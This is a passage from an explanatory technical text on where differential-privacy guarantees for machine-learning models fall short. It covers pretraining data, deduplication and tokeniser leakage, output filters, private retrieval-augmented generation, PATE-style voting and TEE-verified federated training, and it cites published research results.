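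| Where the note enters | Does the stated ε cover it? |
|---|---|
| Web text in the starting model's pretraining data | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Deduplication or tokeniser training before fine-tuning | Only if the calculation includes that step |
| List of text that an output filter blocks | No |
| Documents that the model reads when it answers | No, unless a separate method makes the answers private |

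### Pretraining without differential privacy

Developers usually start from a model pretrained without DP on public data, then fine-tune it with DP on private data. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that language models such as BERT and GPT-2 lose only a little accuracy this way. The gain over private training from scratch can be very large. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that the best classifier trained with DP on ImageNet alone had an accuracy of about 39% at ε = 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

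Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model private when the guarantee covers only its fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly and adds his address. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee holds, because the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data, not the chat messages. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did reproduce his number, which he had posted years earlier with some technical documents in a report to the government.

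Some training data comes from people who never meant to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a long chat transcript whose participants probably did not know it was online. A programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake, and a coding assistant trained on the file reproduced the key for another user, who withdrew the money.

One defence is that the leak happened when the data went online, before anyone trained a model. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a model spreads the data to new contexts. They compare this to collecting someone's scattered personal details and posting them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already accessible. Another defence is that the fine-tuning data are protected. They accept this but object to the label "private model", which suggests protection that the pretraining data do not have. They fear that people whose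 data leak from such a model will lose trust in DP even where it covers everything collected, as in a census. The two sides agree on the mathematics, so a more precise label, such as "fine-tuned with DP on patient notes", would settle much of the dispute.

If a note about one of the hospital's own patients was already on the web, the starting model may reproduce it before fine-tuning begins. If it does, the baseline κ for extracting the note is close to 1, and even a tiny ε for fine-tuning cannot prevent the model from outputting it.

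Benchmark results may also overstate how much pretraining helps with sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learnt to recognise cats and aeroplanes. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it, so its result technically counts as ε = 0. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that many medical tasks have much less in common with web data. They count Berrada and colleagues' X-ray results as evidence that pretraining can still help, but point out that the results don't include a comparison with private training from scratch.

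VaultGemma's technical report argues that private fine-tuning cannot erase what a model has already memorised, and that the risk is greater when anyone can download the weights. VaultGemma avoids this problem by applying DP from the start of pretraining. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that an untrusted starting model can also increase leakage from the fine-tuning data.

### When one record decides what happens to others

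DP-SGD's guarantee applies to datasets that differ by one record when training starts. If an earlier step has already processed the data, adding one record to the original collection may change many records in the training set. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) shows that deduplication, a common way to reduce memorisation, can have this effect.

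Suppose a hospital keeps only one note from each group of near-duplicates before training. Twenty notes each count as duplicates of Alice's, but not of each other. Without Alice's note, all twenty stay in the training set, but with it, the program treats them all as one group and keeps a single note. Adding one note to the original collection therefore changes the training set by about twenty notes. If DP-SGD guarantees ε = 1 for each note it receives, group privacy gives Alice only about ε = 20. An attacker can infer from the absence of the other notes that hers was in the original collection, even if the model retains no trace of it.

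Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 256 near-duplicates of one target image. When DP-SGD's stated ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, they measured an ε of at least 7.5, 17 and 22 for the whole system. With the 128 models they trained, counting right and wrong guesses could prove an ε of at most about 4. These figures therefore presumably depend on an assumption about the shape of the noise, and their exact size is uncertain. The violation itself follows from the argument about neighbouring datasets. DP-SGD's analysis and code were both correct, but the stated ε applied to the dataset after deduplication.

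The effect is also strong without DP. When a filter deleted every copy of a duplicated image before classifiers were trained, an attacker who could add one image per target identified 98% of the targets at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA, which does not exploit the filter, identified 2.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in causes far more memorisation in practice.

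A developer can avoid the problem by designing the filter on public data or by making it private too. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, instead calculate how much an ordinary preprocessing step adds to ε. The answer depends on how many other records one record can change, and by how much. For example, if a program fills in p missing values among n records with the average of the rest, their bound for a simple procedure with Laplace noise is

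total ε = ε × (1 + 2p/(n − p))

With a million records and 10,000 missing values, the total rises by only 2%, because one record barely changes the average. For deduplication, the corresponding bound is ε × (1 + p), where p is at most twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. Even if the largest group has only five members, the bound can reach 11 times the original ε.

These bounds hold only for datasets within a chosen collection, such as those without large groups of duplicates. In the worst case, a new record causes the program to delete all the others, and the bound is no better than group privacy for the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues consider such datasets unrealistic, but somebody who can insert records may be able to create one. They therefore use a private test that stops training from going ahead if the dataset looks too close to a bad case. This restores a guarantee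 for every dataset, with a slightly larger ε.

A filter does not cause this problem if it judges each record separately or compares each record only with the privately trained model, as the outlier filter of Modi and colleagues does.

### Tokenisers and output filters

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. The usual algorithm builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent combinations of characters in the tokeniser's training text, so the vocabulary contains information about that text. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of individual Reddit users, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". If a hospital built a tokeniser from its notes, a frequent patient's surname could become a token. DP-SGD would not hide the surname, because the vocabulary is fixed before the model's training starts.

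A string that occurs only once is unlikely to become a token, so a tokeniser mainly leaks information about repeated text and whole datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that infer whether a tokeniser's training data included a particular dataset, and finds distinctive tokens in commercial tokenisers from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Removing rare tokens weakens the attacks but makes the tokeniser less efficient, and large datasets can remain detectable. *VaultGemma* states that the model uses the same non-private tokeniser as Google's Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini models, so its guarantee does not cover leakage through the vocabulary.

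Output filters can leak single records. Some companies block any output that matches their training data word for word, by checking each output against the original data or a compressed index of it. If the system prints a passage, the passage was not in the data, and if it blocks one that the model would otherwise produce, that passage almost certainly was. An attacker can therefore use the filter to test whether a passage was in the training data, and training the model with DP does not prevent this.

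Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect to estimate that GitHub had last collected training data for its coding assistant, Copilot, in October 2021. In a simulation, they put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys into the filter's index but not into the model's training data, so only the filter could leak them. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries for each.

Security filters can similarly expose users' queries, which a guarantee for the training data does not cover. One defence against attacks on image classifiers rejects any image that closely resembles an earlier query from any user. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted images to such a filter and used its rejections to correctly identify which of 2,000 images other people had already submitted.

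### Documents in the prompt

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds the documents most relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Even a model trained with perfect privacy can copy a document in its prompt. According to *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attackers can write prompts that force a model to repeat the retrieved text.

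*DP-Fusion* (2025) limits how much chosen tokens in a single document, such as a patient's name and age, can influence a model's paraphrase of that document. At ε = 0 those tokens have no influence, and higher values give better text. The guarantee covers only the chosen tokens, so someone has to recognise what is sensitive.

### Answers by noisy vote

A system can protect a whole collection of documents by making its answers private instead of its model, an approach called private prediction. An early method, PATE, splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on every question, and the system adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning answer. The teachers have no DP guarantee, so they must stay secret.

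Suppose a hospital has 100 teacher models, and 90 vote for pneumonia and 10 for bronchitis. Each patient's note is used to train only one teacher, so removing a note can change at most one vote, making the count 89 to 11. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on each count hides that change well and almost never alters the winner. At δ = 10⁻⁵, one such answer has an ε of about 0.5, and a hundred answers have a total of about 6.6. If the vote is 52 to 48, the same noise changes the winner about 39% of the time. If only one note describes a rare drug reaction, only one teacher can have learnt about it. The noise hides that teacher's vote, which protects the note but also means the voting cannot make use of it.

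Every answer uses some of the budget, so researchers have looked for ways to make fewer answers count against it. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) uses the votes to label public data for a new "student" model, and skips questions on which the teachers disagree or which the student can already answer. The hospital can then publish the student, which can answer any number of questions without using more of the budget. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) describes a version in which essentially only close votes use the budget.

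The same idea works without training any teachers. In the voting method described in *SnapAudit* (2025), a system divides the private examples into separate groups and puts each group in its own prompt with the user's question. The language model answers every prompt, and the system adds noise to the label counts and returns the label with the highest count. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) instead selects examples that resemble the question, but it assumes that each user asks only one question.

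*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes systems that mix the predictions of private models with those of a public one. If the total privacy budget is fixed, a longer text leaves less of it for each token, so the output moves closer to what the public model would have written.

Private retrieval systems try to avoid using privacy budget on every token. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes DPSparseVoteRAG, which divides the retrieved documents into random groups that vote on the next token. The system holds a private vote only if a noisy test finds that the groups disagree with the token the model would have chosen without any documents. Another system, DP-KSA, releases a few keywords that are frequent across draft answers, and the model writes the final answer from these keywords alone.

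### A hundred questions about the same documents

Differentially private retrieval systems usually state ε for a single answer. DPSparseVoteRAG beats the same language model without retrieval mostly when ε is at least 10 per answer, and DP-KSA does so from about ε = 2. By simple addition, a hundred answers at ε = 10 give a total ε of 1,000. Better accounting hardly helps at these values. The advanced composition theorem is no better than simple addition once ε reaches about 0.69 per answer. For a hundred answers at ε = 2, even the best possible general bound only reduces the total from 200 to 199.6.

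In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each document its own privacy budget, using Feldman and Zrnic's individual privacy filter. A question uses some of a document's budget only if the document's relevance to it passes a threshold, and the system stops using the document once its budget runs out. If each document can contribute to at most M answers, each using ε_q of its budget, the total privacy loss for any document is at most M × ε_q, however many questions people ask. One version, MURAG, has a fixed threshold, while another, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the budget to choose a suitable threshold for each question.

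Wu and colleagues tested both methods with M = 1 on sets of 100 general-knowledge questions, retrieving from about 20 million Wikipedia documents. At a total ε of 10, both were more accurate in most cases than the same language models without retrieval. Applying DPSparseVoteRAG separately to each question required a total ε above 1,000 to match their accuracy.

The table compares the privacy guarantees of different systems. DP-SynRAG, in the last row, generates a synthetic copy of the documents under DP and then searches only that copy.

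| System | What the stated ε covers | Stated ε | Bound on ε for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 2 to 40 | 200 to 4,000 |
| DP-KSA | One answer | 1 to 8 | 100 to 800 |
| MURAG, with M = 1 | One document, over all answers | 10 | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | The synthetic copy | 10 | 10 |

MURAG's total privacy loss is low, but each document becomes unavailable after one use. Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, calculates that the chance of a document still being available falls to 50% after about 70 questions if 1% of questions use it, and after fewer than three if a quarter do. A doctor who asks several questions about one patient could therefore get a good answer only to the first. The system can reuse its earlier answers without further privacy loss, since that is post-processing, but they may not contain the information needed to answer the next question.

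Related questions also reduced the quality of retrieval. On the general-knowledge questions, 72% to 79% of the documents that MURAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. On 400 questions that formed chains about the same people and places, the share fell to 17.6%. MURAG-ADA raised the share to 40.7% and answered these questions more accurately than MURAG.

Wu and colleagues also tried a membership attack on a database of about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, asking 30 questions about each target. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5 at ε = 10. The guarantee does not explain this drop, because ε = 10 would allow an AUC of 0.99995. With M = 1, the target becomes unavailable after the first question that uses it, which defeats an attack that relies on many questions. Zhang adds that the conversations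 outside the database came from a different distribution, so the test may partly have measured differences in content.

The stated ε also protects one document, not one patient. For a patient with 20 documents, group privacy turns ε = 10 into 200. None of the systems in the table can let users see the original sources either. If Alice's letter is not in the database, the system cannot display it, so DP requires

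Pr[system displays the letter] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

A chatbot that always shows the documents behind its answers violates differential privacy for any useful δ, no matter how much noise it adds to the answers.

A synthetic copy avoids these limits on use, because people can search and quote it as often as they like. But a detail missing from the copy can't help answer any later question, and rare details are the most likely to be missing. When Wu and colleagues tried another method for making private synthetic text, the answers were often worse than with no retrieval, even at ε = 200. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, generate better text with less privacy loss by first grouping similar documents, so that the next-token predictions based on them agree more. Part of their guarantee depends on the data, and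 they can state it only after generating the text.

### Checking the guarantee from outside

A patient normally has to trust the hospital's word that it used DP. A cryptographic proof could show that training followed the stated procedure, but according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, such proofs can make training take more than 1,000 times as much computation, even for a model with ten million parameters. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an alternative that needs less computation. It is an isolated part of a computer that hides its memory from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

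Google announced a training system of this kind in October 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it trains models for Gboard, the Android keyboard:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with a policy that names it as the only program allowed to read the data.
2. Each phone checks that the policy is in the log, encrypts its training data and uploads them.
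3. A key server, which itself runs in a TEE, releases the decryption keys only to a TEE running the named program.
4. The program trains the model with DP, and only the results that it is written to release leave the TEE.

In Google's older federated system, phone owners could not check what the server did with the gradients their phones sent. Now anyone can read the training program, including the part that adds the noise.

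The new system also needs less noise because it collects all the uploads before training starts and can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone took part at most three times, compared with eight in the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Its privacy loss was 0.215 instead of 0.641 in zCDP, a measure related to Rényi DP. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives ε ≈ 4.7 instead of 8.3, a smaller proportional reduction than in zCDP.

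Outsiders can use the log to verify which program ran, but not whether the program is correct. Daly and colleagues leave the program's author to ensure that every released result is private, and outsiders have to find any mistakes by reading the code. A miscalculated noise level would pass the automatic checks, though it would be visible. So far the system has trained models with up to ten million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

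The hardware has weaknesses too. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all Google employees, identify several side channels in Google's platform that an insider could use to get around the DP guarantee. They show how adding DP noise can reduce the leakage from two of these, and have implemented one of the fixes.
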